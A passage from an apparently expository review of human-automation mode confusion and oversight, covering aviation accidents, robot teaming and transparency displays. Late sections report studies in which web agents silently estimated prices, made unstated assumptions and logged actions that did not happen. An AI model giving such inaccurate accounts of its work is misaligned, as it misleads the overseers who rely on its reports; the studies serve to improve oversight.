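Rushby answers that the search is for designs that invite errors, so the model of a pilot's thinking has to be plausible but need not be accurate for any particular pilot. Human factors specialists can base such a model on training materials or on ordinary expectations, such as that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. He also suggests using the instruction manual as the model, which tests whether the manual is right without guessing what pilots believe. For pilots moving from the Airbus A320 to the A340, an analyst could compare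 a model of the old aircraft with the logic of the new one to find what the training should emphasize. He cites a proposal by Denis Javaux and Peter Polson that people simplify their models in predictable ways, dropping the parts they rarely use. If that is right, an analyst could apply the same simplifications to the training material.

Leveson's method avoids the problem by using no operator model. Analysts examine a formal description of the machine for about 15 features known to cause trouble, including indirect mode changes. Looking for indirect mode changes led her and Palmer to the change to ALT CAP. But finding one of these features only gives analysts a reason to look more closely, whereas the checker's path shows exactly how a surprise would happen.

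The simple pilot model also leaves out a lot, including the possibility that a pilot who knows how the capture works may forget it during a busy climb. Rushby represents one kind of lapse by adding a rule that can flip the pilot's expectation at any moment, which produces many errors. He then adds a light that shows whether the capture is armed, and has the modeled pilot check it before every action. With the repaired design, the pilot's expectation is then correct after each action. The simulator studies of pilots' eye movements suggest that real pilots would not check the light that consistently.

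An error path also doesn't show how often the error will happen. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang) extends formal analysis to include that probability. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulations of pilots and automation, which can include the timing and physics that a small state machine omits. Rushby wanted the checker to supplement experiments with pilots. He reported that in hardware design, searching a simplified model completely tends to find more problems than testing part of the real system.

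### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX accidents killed 346 people. False sensor readings contributed, but so did the design of MCAS, the automatic function that pushed the nose down. Pilots could not have predicted how it would behave.

The MAX's new engines gave it a tendency to pitch up. Partly to limit retraining, Boeing wanted it to fly like the previous model, the 737NG, on which its certification was based. MCAS had the fairly narrow goal of reproducing the NG's pitching behaviour and the feel of its control column. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the wings were at a steep angle to the airflow, it pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, a large surface on the tail. It relied on a sensor to detect when the aircraft was close to a stall.

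In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues compare the logic of the stabilizer system with what a pilot could know about it. An electric motor moves the stabilizer on commands from the pilots' thumb switches, the autopilot, an older function called speed trim, and MCAS. If an automatic system fails and keeps driving the stabilizer the wrong way, the pilot naturally reacts by moving the control column in the opposite direction. A switch under the cockpit floor detects this and stops the motor.

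MCAS was meant to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up, but that safeguard would have let the pilot's pull stop MCAS. Boeing's design therefore disabled the floor switch whenever MCAS was moving the nose down.

A single input reveals the disagreement between the models. Suppose the motor is pushing the nose down and the pilot pulls back. A pilot trained on the NG expects the motor to stop, but it stops only if the autopilot or speed trim gave the command, and keeps running if MCAS did. In Degani and Heymann's terms, the moment before the pull is an augmenting state. Nothing in the cockpit showed which system was moving the stabilizer, so even a pilot who had heard of MCAS could not tell what pulling back would do. Barshi and colleagues describe the system as apparently non-deterministic, meaning that the same action seems to have different results at random, although the designer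 could predict each one.

The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed five months later, supposedly did, and had received a reminder of the procedure for disabling it.

On the Lion Air flight, the crew unknowingly armed MCAS by retracting the flaps after take-off, as they normally would. The captain countered the first nose-down movement with his thumb switch and had the flaps partly extended again, which kept MCAS from acting. The flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out, but they were retracted again. The captain then used the thumb switch to undo 21 successive MCAS activations without mentioning it to the first officer. The aircraft was flying normally when he handed over the controls, but the first officer did not correct the next activations enough,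 and the aircraft dived into the sea. This time a person had silently compensated for the problem, and the colleague who took over had no sign of how much correction the aircraft needed.

This analysis benefits from hindsight. Boeing's engineers had disabled the floor switch deliberately, so they would have learned nothing new about their own logic from a model of the machine. Comparing it with a pilot's model might have led them to consider how the change would look from the cockpit, and Barshi and colleagues suggest a prominent mode display, an alert or better training as possible remedies. A model of the stabilizer alone would still have left out much of what happened. The Lion Air captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall as the aircraft left the runway, and alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes followed, all before MCAS activated. The 737 has separate instruments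 for each pilot, and the crew, under severe stress, had to work out which set was wrong.

### What each partner needs from the other

Comparing models can show that an operator will be surprised, but only after designers have divided the work between operator and machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed a method for robots, Coactive Design, that helps designers decide earlier how the two will support each other.

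Designers break a job into subtasks and list what each one requires, such as sensing an object or deciding on a route. They then fill in a colour-coded table that rates the person and the machine on every subtask, first with the person performing it and the machine supporting, then with the roles reversed. The performer is green if it can do the subtask alone, yellow if it can do so but not with perfect reliability, orange if it has only some of the ability required, and red if it has none. The supporter is green if its help makes the work more efficient, yellow if its help makes the result more reliable, orange if the performer cannot do without its help, and red if it can give no useful help.

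The designers then choose which combinations to support and work out what each requires. In an example from Terrence Fong's work in 2001, a robot can steer around obstacles but is unreliable at judging whether it could drive through one, as it could with tall grass. A person could help with that judgement if the design meets three requirements. The person has to see the obstacle (observability), the person's answer has to change what the robot does (directability), and the person has to be able to count on the robot to ask before it proceeds (predictability). Fong met all three with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and asked a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

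Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. For the hose, the team's analysis led to these decisions:

| Subtask | Robot | Operator | What the team built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out footsteps | Able | Little help, because of a network delay of at least half a second | A more reliable walking program |
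| Recognizing the hose | Unable | Able | A virtual hose that the operator places in the robot's 3D map |
| Positioning the hand | Able, but unreliable | Able, but unreliable | Controls for both, and a preview of the arm that turns red if the position is out of reach |
| Verifying the grasp | Unable | Able, with a suitable view | A 3D view that the operator can turn to any angle |

The virtual hose also helped the operator correct the robot's estimate of its own position. As that estimate drifted, the virtual hose moved away from the real one on the screen, so the operator could see the error and fix it by dragging the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such corrections over five runs. Without them, the robot might well have executed the reach correctly but in the wrong place.

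The table also showed why a script for grasping the hose often failed. To save effort, the team had recorded a successful grasp for the robot to replay, but the robot could not tell whether it was holding the hose, and the operator no longer had a chance to check. Playing the script one step at a time, with a preview of each movement, let the operator spot a bad grasp, but the only remedy was to abort and start again. The team finally let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. In the competition, half of the 50 scripts in the hose runs needed some intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

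Johnson and colleagues' team came first with 52 of 60 possible points, and the runner-up scored 39, but both teams' robots fell 12 times. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in skill, software and experience. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method.

Interdependence analysis can also cover the job that the Fitts list left out at the waterworks, telling the controller about a change of plan. An interdependence table would have a row for choosing the level, with the controller marked red, and the designer would have to ask how the technician's latest choice reaches the controller and how the technician knows it has arrived. But the table records abilities and is built on the assumption that both partners are working on the same job. A designer who never thinks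 of the target changing during the night will not add the row.

### Two decision loops

State machines also need rules that somebody can write down, but a language model has no list of modes, and the same request can produce different actions on different days. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a looser analysis for systems that contain AI. In engineering, "left shifting" means moving a test to an earlier stage of a project.

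The method treats the person and the machine as each running a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of what they observe), deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. The analyst draws both loops in one diagram and marks every point where something passes from one to the other. For each point, the analyst answers a list of general questions about what could go wrong, rewrites the answers to fit the specific system, and traces the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram.

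Some questions concern people, such as whether they will use the output as the designer intended, rely on it where they shouldn't, or ignore it. Others concern the machine's output:

- **Accuracy:** how likely is an acceptable response?
- **Bias:** do the unacceptable responses follow a pattern?
- **Variability:** does the same input give the same response each time?
- **Stability:** does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
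- **Uncertainty:** does the system take account of how reliable its inputs are, and report how confident it is?
- **Robustness:** does performance decline gradually near the limits of what the system was designed for?

Larwood and colleagues apply this to an invented AI system that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. They based the scenario on an incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. In the diagram, a recommendation passes from the machine's "decide" stage to the controller's "observe" stage. The recommended sequence might keep changing, or take too long to understand. They trace these problems forwards to their effects and backwards to their causes. The controller might learn to ignore the system or might accept sequences without understanding them. The cause might be unusual data or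 an oversensitive response to small changes. One possible remedy for oversensitivity is hysteresis, which makes a system wait for a larger change before it switches. For example, a warning light that turns red below 48 per cent and green only above 52 will not flicker when the reading hovers around 50.

The example is illustrative, and Larwood and colleagues give no evidence that the method finds more problems than existing ones. The example also contains a goal mismatch that none of the six questions about the machine directly addresses. The invented system is meant to keep delays from spreading to other flights, but when an aircraft declares an emergency, the controller wants it to land quickly, even if every other flight is late. A stable, accurate and easily understood recommendation could still serve the wrong goal. Larwood and colleagues recognize that an operator's intent and a machine's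 goals can conflict where the loops meet, and they invite others to add questions. It would be useful to ask what the machine is trying to minimize or maximize, and when the operator would stop wanting that.

### What certification asks for

US law already requires some of what these methods are used to check. Section 25.1302 of the airworthiness standards for large aircraft, which the FAA adopted in 2013, requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely perform all the tasks associated with the flight-deck equipment they use. The equipment must give crews the information they need in a clear form and make them aware of the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. Any of its behaviour that matters to the operation must be "predictable and unambiguous", and crews must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help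 crews manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

These requirements correspond closely to observability, predictability and directability. An autopilot that cancels a level-off when the pilot adjusts the rate of climb would be hard to justify as predictable. However, the rule does not require manufacturers to compare formal models, and a manufacturer that tests a design only with pilots in a simulator may never encounter the critical tenth of a second.

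In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes human-AI cooperation from collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps users achieve their own goals under a predefined division of work. In collaboration, users and the system work jointly towards a common goal, and EASA expects them to share an understanding of the situation and to adjust strategies and the division of tasks as they go. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover human-AI teaming as well as simpler forms of assistance.

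## Showing the operator what the machine is trying to do

Even after a designer has removed every error state from a machine's logic, the operator still has to know what state the machine is in. The waterworks controller may behave exactly as its manual describes, but before opening a drain, the technician needs to know that the controller is holding the tank at 80 per cent.

### Noticing more than you were looking for

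Woods and Sarter define observability in terms of the mental work it takes to extract meaning from the available data. They distinguish this from data availability, which means only that the data exist somewhere. On the *Royal Majesty*, the letters DR were available throughout, but an officer had to notice them and then infer that every position shown on the bridge now came from an estimate.

Their test of observability is demanding because a display passes only if it helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. An operator who suspects a mismatch can find it with almost any display, by searching through menus if necessary, but most operators with a mismatch don't suspect one. A designer could apply the test to the waterworks by asking technicians to check a pump's temperature and seeing whether they also notice that the target level is wrong. Asking them to read out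 the target would test only whether the number is legible.

Woods and Sarter add that what is informative depends on the situation and on the observer's goals and expectations. For example, "Holding 80%" is routine on most nights but alarming on a night when somebody finds a crack.

They want new displays of automation to meet three criteria. Feedback should be transition-oriented, so that a change of mode stands out as an event. It should be future-oriented, showing what ought to happen next and when, because most displays show only the current settings. It should also be pattern-based, so that a pilot can spot something abnormal at a glance without reading and combining several items.

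### Mode labels, maps and profiles

The mode labels on an airliner's main flight display do badly on all three criteria. They are short codes above the speed, attitude and altitude readings. When the mode changes, a different code appears in the same place, and the pilot has to remember what it implies. Woods and Sarter doubted that minor changes to the labels or telling pilots to look harder would help much.

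On a Boeing 777, a pilot may need to read three labels to tell whether anything is controlling the speed, and the Asiana crew had all three in front of them. The first is the autothrottle label. If it reads SPD, the autothrottle is holding the speed. If it reads HOLD, the autothrottle is not, and the pilot has to check the second label to see whether the pitch mode controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Even then, the answer depends on the third label, which shows whether the autopilot is on.

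A proposed redesign keeps the mode labels and adds a green border around each reading that the automation is controlling. If the autothrottle stops controlling speed and nothing else takes over, the border around the speed reading, which pilots look at often, disappears. In a simulator experiment, 12 qualified pilots and 8 aerospace engineers watched five flight scenarios and had to call out changes in speed, altitude and mode labels while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. With the borders, their eyes rested on each point for less time and they reported a lower workload, but their pupil size, a rough indicator of mental effort, did not change significantly.

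These results suggest that the new display is easier to read. They don't show that it prevents mode confusion, because participants only had to report that a label had changed, not explain what the change meant. The autopilot was also on in every scenario, whereas the Asiana pilot had disconnected it. The borders form a better pattern than the labels and make some transitions easier to see, but they still don't show what will happen next.

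The moving map, which shows the aircraft's position and planned route from above, does much better. Woods and Sarter call it a "tremendous example" of what they want. A pilot can see at a glance where the aircraft is going and spot a wrong turn in the programmed route before the aircraft reaches it. However, the map is misleading if its position data is wrong. The *Royal Majesty*'s electronic map clearly showed the ship on track when it was actually off course.

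For climbs and descents, Woods and Sarter suggest some form of vertical profile display, which would show the flight path from the side. This could have helped the 747 pilots whose autopilot was in the wrong altitude mode during the cruise. The aircraft flew level in either mode, but the display would have shown its future path sloping down at the descent point in the right mode and staying flat in the wrong one. The display would have to calculate that path from the active mode. If it drew the stored flight plan instead, the path would slope down in both cases and falsely reassure the crew. Woods and Sarter consider vertical displays much harder to design than maps because the problem involves time as well as all three dimensions of space.

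### Warnings that build up

An autopilot can be in the correct mode with the correct target and still hide a problem, as when it silently compensates for ice on a wing. In a well-coordinated human crew, the pilot flying would mention that the aircraft was getting harder to hold level, or a colleague would notice the effort and ask about it. Woods and Sarter want displays to give similar signs when the automation is having trouble, taking extreme action or approaching the limit of its authority, and when two systems are competing for the same control surface.

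An alarm could sound when the correction passes a threshold, but it is hard to find a threshold that works. In the earlier example, the autopilot can apply ten units of correction and the ice requires another half unit every minute. An alarm at nine units sounds after 18 minutes and leaves the crew two minutes to prepare, or only 30 seconds if the ice builds up four times as fast. Lowering the threshold to three units gives them 14 minutes in the slow case. But if ordinary turbulence often requires four units, the alarm will also sound on many flights when nothing is wrong, and crews will learn to ignore it.

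A future-oriented warning could use the time remaining. If *u* is the current correction and *r* is the rate at which it is growing, the autopilot will reach its limit in

(10 − *u*) / *r*

A warning set for four minutes before the limit would give the crew the same time to prepare however fast the ice builds up. It would come at eight units when the buildup is slow and at two units when it is fast. But the calculation needs a reliable value for *r*, and a gust can make the correction grow quickly for a few seconds. The system would therefore have to average over a longer period, which delays the warning.

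Woods and Sarter recommend feedback that escalates in stages. When the automation is correcting for an icy wing, the display might always show the correction as a bar, add the time remaining once a steady trend appears, and sound a tone only when the pilot needs to prepare to take over. They warn against sounding a tone every time the automation adjusts the trim, because the crew needs to know about trouble, not every action. A constant warning can also distract pilots from something more serious.

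They would use tests with crews to decide how noticeable each stage should be, when it should begin and how much information it should give. They also want designers to consider related problems together. Adding an alarm after every incident would give crews more data but make it harder to pick out what matters.

### Goals, reasons and predictions

Automation that recommends plans has more information to show the operator than a mode and a target. Chen, Procci and colleagues, who were working mainly on robots and planning software at the US Army Research Laboratory, sort this information into three levels in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

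| Level | What the display shows | Example from the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Holding 80 per cent, three pumps running |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | Water is leaving faster than two pumps can replace it |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, with their uncertainty | The pumps will probably reach their limit in 20 minutes |

The levels correspond to Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Each of Endsley's stages builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues do not think a display always needs all three levels. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

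Chen and colleagues judge a display by whether operators accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They do not expect transparency to always increase trust, because a good display should make an operator trust an unreliable machine less.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested this with college students who supervised a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of information outside the agent's calculations, such as what the commander wanted, so the experiment included a form of goal mismatch.

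The simplest display showed only the plan. Another added the agent's reasoning about matters such as speed and sensor coverage, and the fullest also showed what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives figures for how often the students made the right choice, and the last column of this table is derived from them.

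| Display | Accepted a right plan (%) | Rejected a wrong plan (%) | Good decisions in eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76 | 55 | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87 | 67 | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89 | 81 | 6.9 |

Students who saw only the plan did little better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have given them five good decisions out of eight. Adding the agent's reasoning helped them both accept right plans and reject wrong ones. The uncertainty information helped mainly with rejecting wrong plans, perhaps because it pointed to things the student might know and the agent did not. The fuller displays did not increase response time or workload. Even with the fullest display, though, students accepted nearly one wrong plan in five.

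*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a replication by Stowers and colleagues with a slightly different interface. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload did not rise, but people took longer to respond. The slower responses seem more natural, since there was more to read.

Other experiments found that extra information could be useless or harmful. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments in which participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. In the first, people accepted fewer bad suggestions when RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When it also said how old that information was, they became about as complacent as people who had seen no reason. The age was accurate and relevant but ambiguous,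 because fog reported an hour ago might or might not have cleared.

In the second experiment, participants already had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons did not clearly help them overall. Participants who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others when RoboLeader gave reasons. Reasons may be most useful to operators who have no other way to judge a recommendation.

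The 2018 paper also describes an experiment with a robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers. Showing people predicted outcomes helped them understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate what it would do, but adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

Bhaskara's review covers five studies from this line of research. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding its predictions or uncertainty did not do so reliably. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, and none tested directly whether participants had formed a more accurate mental model of the agent. It is therefore unclear why transparency helped when it did.

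Research on shipping is somewhat more encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. A dissertation on collision avoidance, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The general trend across 17 controlled experiments in safety-critical work also favours transparency, though the effects vary with the task, the type of agent and how well designers fit the extra information into the main display.

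### Plans and traces of AI agents

In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent sometimes recommended the wrong plan, but the information supporting its recommendation was always accurate. The information on displays for AI agents isn't guaranteed to be accurate, because much of it is the agent's own description of its work. These displays typically show a plan before the agent starts, a trace of its actions as it works and a summary at the end.

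Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. Users can review the agent's plan, watch the browser live, and look back through screenshots and descriptions of each action. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with AI agents, ran three tasks at once. Together with the agent, they got the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting recipes, and ten of twelve at working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

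In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two users found out about this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

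A plan view would probably not have revealed either problem. A plan to look up the daily and annual prices and compare them is correct whether or not the family lives in Washington. The agent only had to make a choice when it reached the form and had to decide whether to tick a box for Washington residents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

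The trace contained the relevant details, but users found it long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tried three shorter displays with twelve users, eight of whom had taken part before. The displays were a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a written summary with its claims linked to screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

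When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked summary and 65 per cent with the specification. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. The specification also took the longest to use. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a poor reason for confidence, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them.

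### When the agent's report is wrong

A false statement in a trace can mislead a user even when the correct information is on the same screen. In one user's pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart according to the log, and the user read this and believed it. The browser showed only two items, but the user would have needed a reason to check it against the log.

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the user to the relevant screenshot and text. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, which newer models have surpassed, so its error rate is a poor guide to how current agents perform. People's difficulty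 in checking its answers is probably a less dated finding.

Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from no longer rejecting correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average rating of 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6.

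The ticks may partly explain this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly recorded, in the middle of a long trace, that it had met a requirement, the display showed a prominent green tick. With only twelve participants, the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in performance between the two displays.

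Automatic tests seem to offer a better check, because they run the agent's work instead of relying on its description. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a planted defect in the other two. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality.

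Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the tests had missed. For 34 of the 43 they failed to fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the test result, but often not of a kind that could expose the defect.

One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again would give the same result with or without this defect, so that result has a likelihood ratio of 1. A charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero. Across the tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases. In five of those they did not realize what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

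A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only weak evidence that one success can undo the effect of a visible failure.

### Too much to read

These results support the objection that displays can overload operators or make them too confident. A better display would give more prominence to whatever could reveal a mismatch and less to everything else. Leaving information out is a poor solution because operators can't object to an assumption they never see.

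For the aquarium task, this means showing "assumed you are not a Washington resident" and "child's price not found, estimated" above the list of completed steps. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues praised the lists of assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had failed to find. For code, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing what a passing test establishes and which requirements nobody has tested, but they did not build or test such a display.

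Mittal and colleagues propose arranging an agent's actions by goal and sub-goal instead of in the order they happened. A user could then see, for example, that the agent had searched three ticket websites to find a child's price, and could judge whether that served the original request, which is the question that matters for goal mismatch. However, if the agent itself assigns each action to a goal, those assignments could also be wrong, so users would still need access to the websites, files or test results.

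Another approach is to show the user decisions as the agent makes them, instead of one long trace at the end. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) presents PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that works in separate steps the user can inspect and change. The paper compared PISTA with a baseline agent in a study of 16 people. It reports that users recognized their own intent in the agent's actions and caught errors that a review afterwards would have missed. These results are promising, but the study was too small to show how many errors people would catch in everyday work.

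Following each step also takes time that users may have hoped to save. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* points out that oversight tools generally assume people have the time and motivation to inspect the work deliberately. Someone waiting for an agent often has a short break of unpredictable length, long enough to read one assumption but probably not a page of them.

A display can show users where an agent's goal differs from their own without letting them correct it. In the final Magentic-UI study, three of the twelve participants disagreed with assumptions on the screen and would have changed them if the task had been their own, but the display gave them no way to do so.

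## Letting the operator set and change the machine's goals

A display that reveals a mismatch is of limited use if the operator can correct it only by taking over the whole task. Woods and Sarter cite earlier work on such all-or-nothing arrangements in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation, and consider them a poor way for people and machines to cooperate. The operator cannot use what they know about the situation to guide the machine, and loses its help after taking over.

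Directability gives the operator choices between these extremes. A technician who can change the waterworks controller's target from 80 to 40 per cent corrects the goal while the controller keeps running the pumps. Woods and Sarter want operators to be able to sometimes dictate a few decisions in detail and sometimes make only a broad correction. They admit that designing for both is difficult.

### China Airlines flight 140

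A takeover can also be incomplete without the operator knowing it. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. For about half a minute during the approach, the pilot flying the plane had pushed the nose down while the autopilot acted to raise it.

The pilot and the autopilot were using different parts of the tail. The pilot's control wheel moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal stabilizer. The autopilot can also tilt the whole stabilizer, which has about three times the elevators' area. The trouble began when the first officer accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The times in this table are in seconds after that moment, calculated from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft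 Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

| Seconds | Event | Stabilizer angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At about 1,070 feet, the first officer triggers the lever while flying by hand, and thrust increases | −5.3° |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, still in go-around mode | −5.3° |
| 13–31 | The first officer pushes the wheel forward while the autopilot tilts the stabilizer | Moves to −12.3°, near the nose-up limit |
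| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots | −12.3° |
| 52 | Automatic stall protection adds thrust, which pushes the nose up further | −12.3° |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward | −12.3° |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust, and the aircraft climbs steeply | −12.3°, then partly back |
| 86 | After reaching about 1,730 feet, the aircraft drops its nose and dives | −7.4° |
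| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground | |

The captain noticed the wrong goal quickly. Five seconds after the first officer triggered the lever by mistake, the captain told him so, and he later pointed out twice that go-around mode was still active. Changing the mode was harder because the crew had to select both a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode. Pressing the landing-mode button did not do this, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission inferred that the crew had probably tried only that button.

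Pushing the wheel must also have seemed like a way to regain control. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot. In landing and go-around modes, it overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators but left the autopilot in control of the stabilizer. The autopilot then tilted the stabilizer to counter the push. For a while the two inputs roughly cancelled out, and the aircraft descended much as the first officer wanted, which hid the growing conflict.

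The manual cautioned pilots against overriding the autopilot in these modes, but it also described the override as protection against abnormal autopilot behavior. A pilot who suspected a malfunction could therefore use the manual to justify either pushing or not pushing.

Disconnecting the autopilots did not correct the severe imbalance they had caused. Two seconds later, the first officer told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The stabilizer's position indicators were on the console between the seats, outside the pilots' view when they looked ahead and hard to read at night. The warning sound for stabilizer movement did not operate while the autopilot was engaged. The captain therefore took over without knowing why the wheel was so heavy.

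The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which pilots and autopilots worked against each other in this way. In the 1991 incident, an A310 near Moscow pitched up to about 88 degrees and repeatedly climbed steeply before the crew recovered. In June 1993, Airbus issued a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed with more than 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when a flight control computer next needed repair, but none had needed repair by the time of the accident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of this situation, and French and American regulators made it compulsory later in 1994.

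The commission listed twelve causal factors, including the captain's late takeover and poor coordination between the pilots, so the override was only a small part of the explanation. But an operator who resists the machine needs to know whether doing so ends its control or merely competes with it. On this A300 that depended on the mode, and on modified aircraft it also depended on the altitude.

### Limits and priorities

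An operator can direct a machine without operating its controls by setting limits on what it may do. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for satellites that inspect other satellites. An onboard neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, chooses each movement. Separate software then checks that choice against limits such as minimum distance, maximum speed and minimum battery charge.

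If the network's choice breaks a limit, one version of this software substitutes the closest action that doesn't. With *u* as a possible action and *u*\* as the one the network chose, it finds the *u* that minimizes

‖*u*\* − *u*‖²

among all actions that satisfy the limits. Suppose a similar filter at the waterworks has a limit of 40 litres a second on the flow into the cracked tank. A request for 30 passes unchanged, and a request for 60 becomes 40. If the fire service also requires a flow of at least 50, no action satisfies both limits, and somebody has to decide which one matters more.

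The satellite operator can drag the limits into order of priority on a dashboard, change the limits' values, and turn off those a mission doesn't need. A planned timeline feature would show when and why the software altered one of the network's actions.

The operator has less control over the network's goals. Before the mission, the operator can compare the predicted paths of several trained networks, some of which save fuel while others work faster, and choose one. Hobbs and colleagues had hoped to let operators change the balance between mission goals in real time, but the method was not mature enough to include. Once the operator has picked a network, they have few ways to redirect it other than overriding it with scripted commands. An operator could use the dashboard to keep a satellite at a safe distance, but it would be less useful for getting a different part of the target inspected.

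The network could instead have learned what the operator wanted. Hobbs and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which teams playing a cooperative game did better when the AI recognized its partner's role and adapted to changes in it. Hobbs and colleagues chose the dashboard to keep goals aligned. The operator can check an explicit setting, but a wrong one stays wrong until somebody changes it, as the waterworks target did.

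Hobbs and colleagues present mock-ups and leave tests with operators to future work. They found that networks trained without a penalty when the safety software intervened came to depend on it in risky situations. An operator who turns off a limit may therefore expose behaviour that the software had been correcting.

### Consent and exception

An operator can also direct a machine one action at a time. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects. If the waterworks controller proposes starting a third pump while the technician is too busy on the telephone to respond, the pump stays off under consent and starts under exception.

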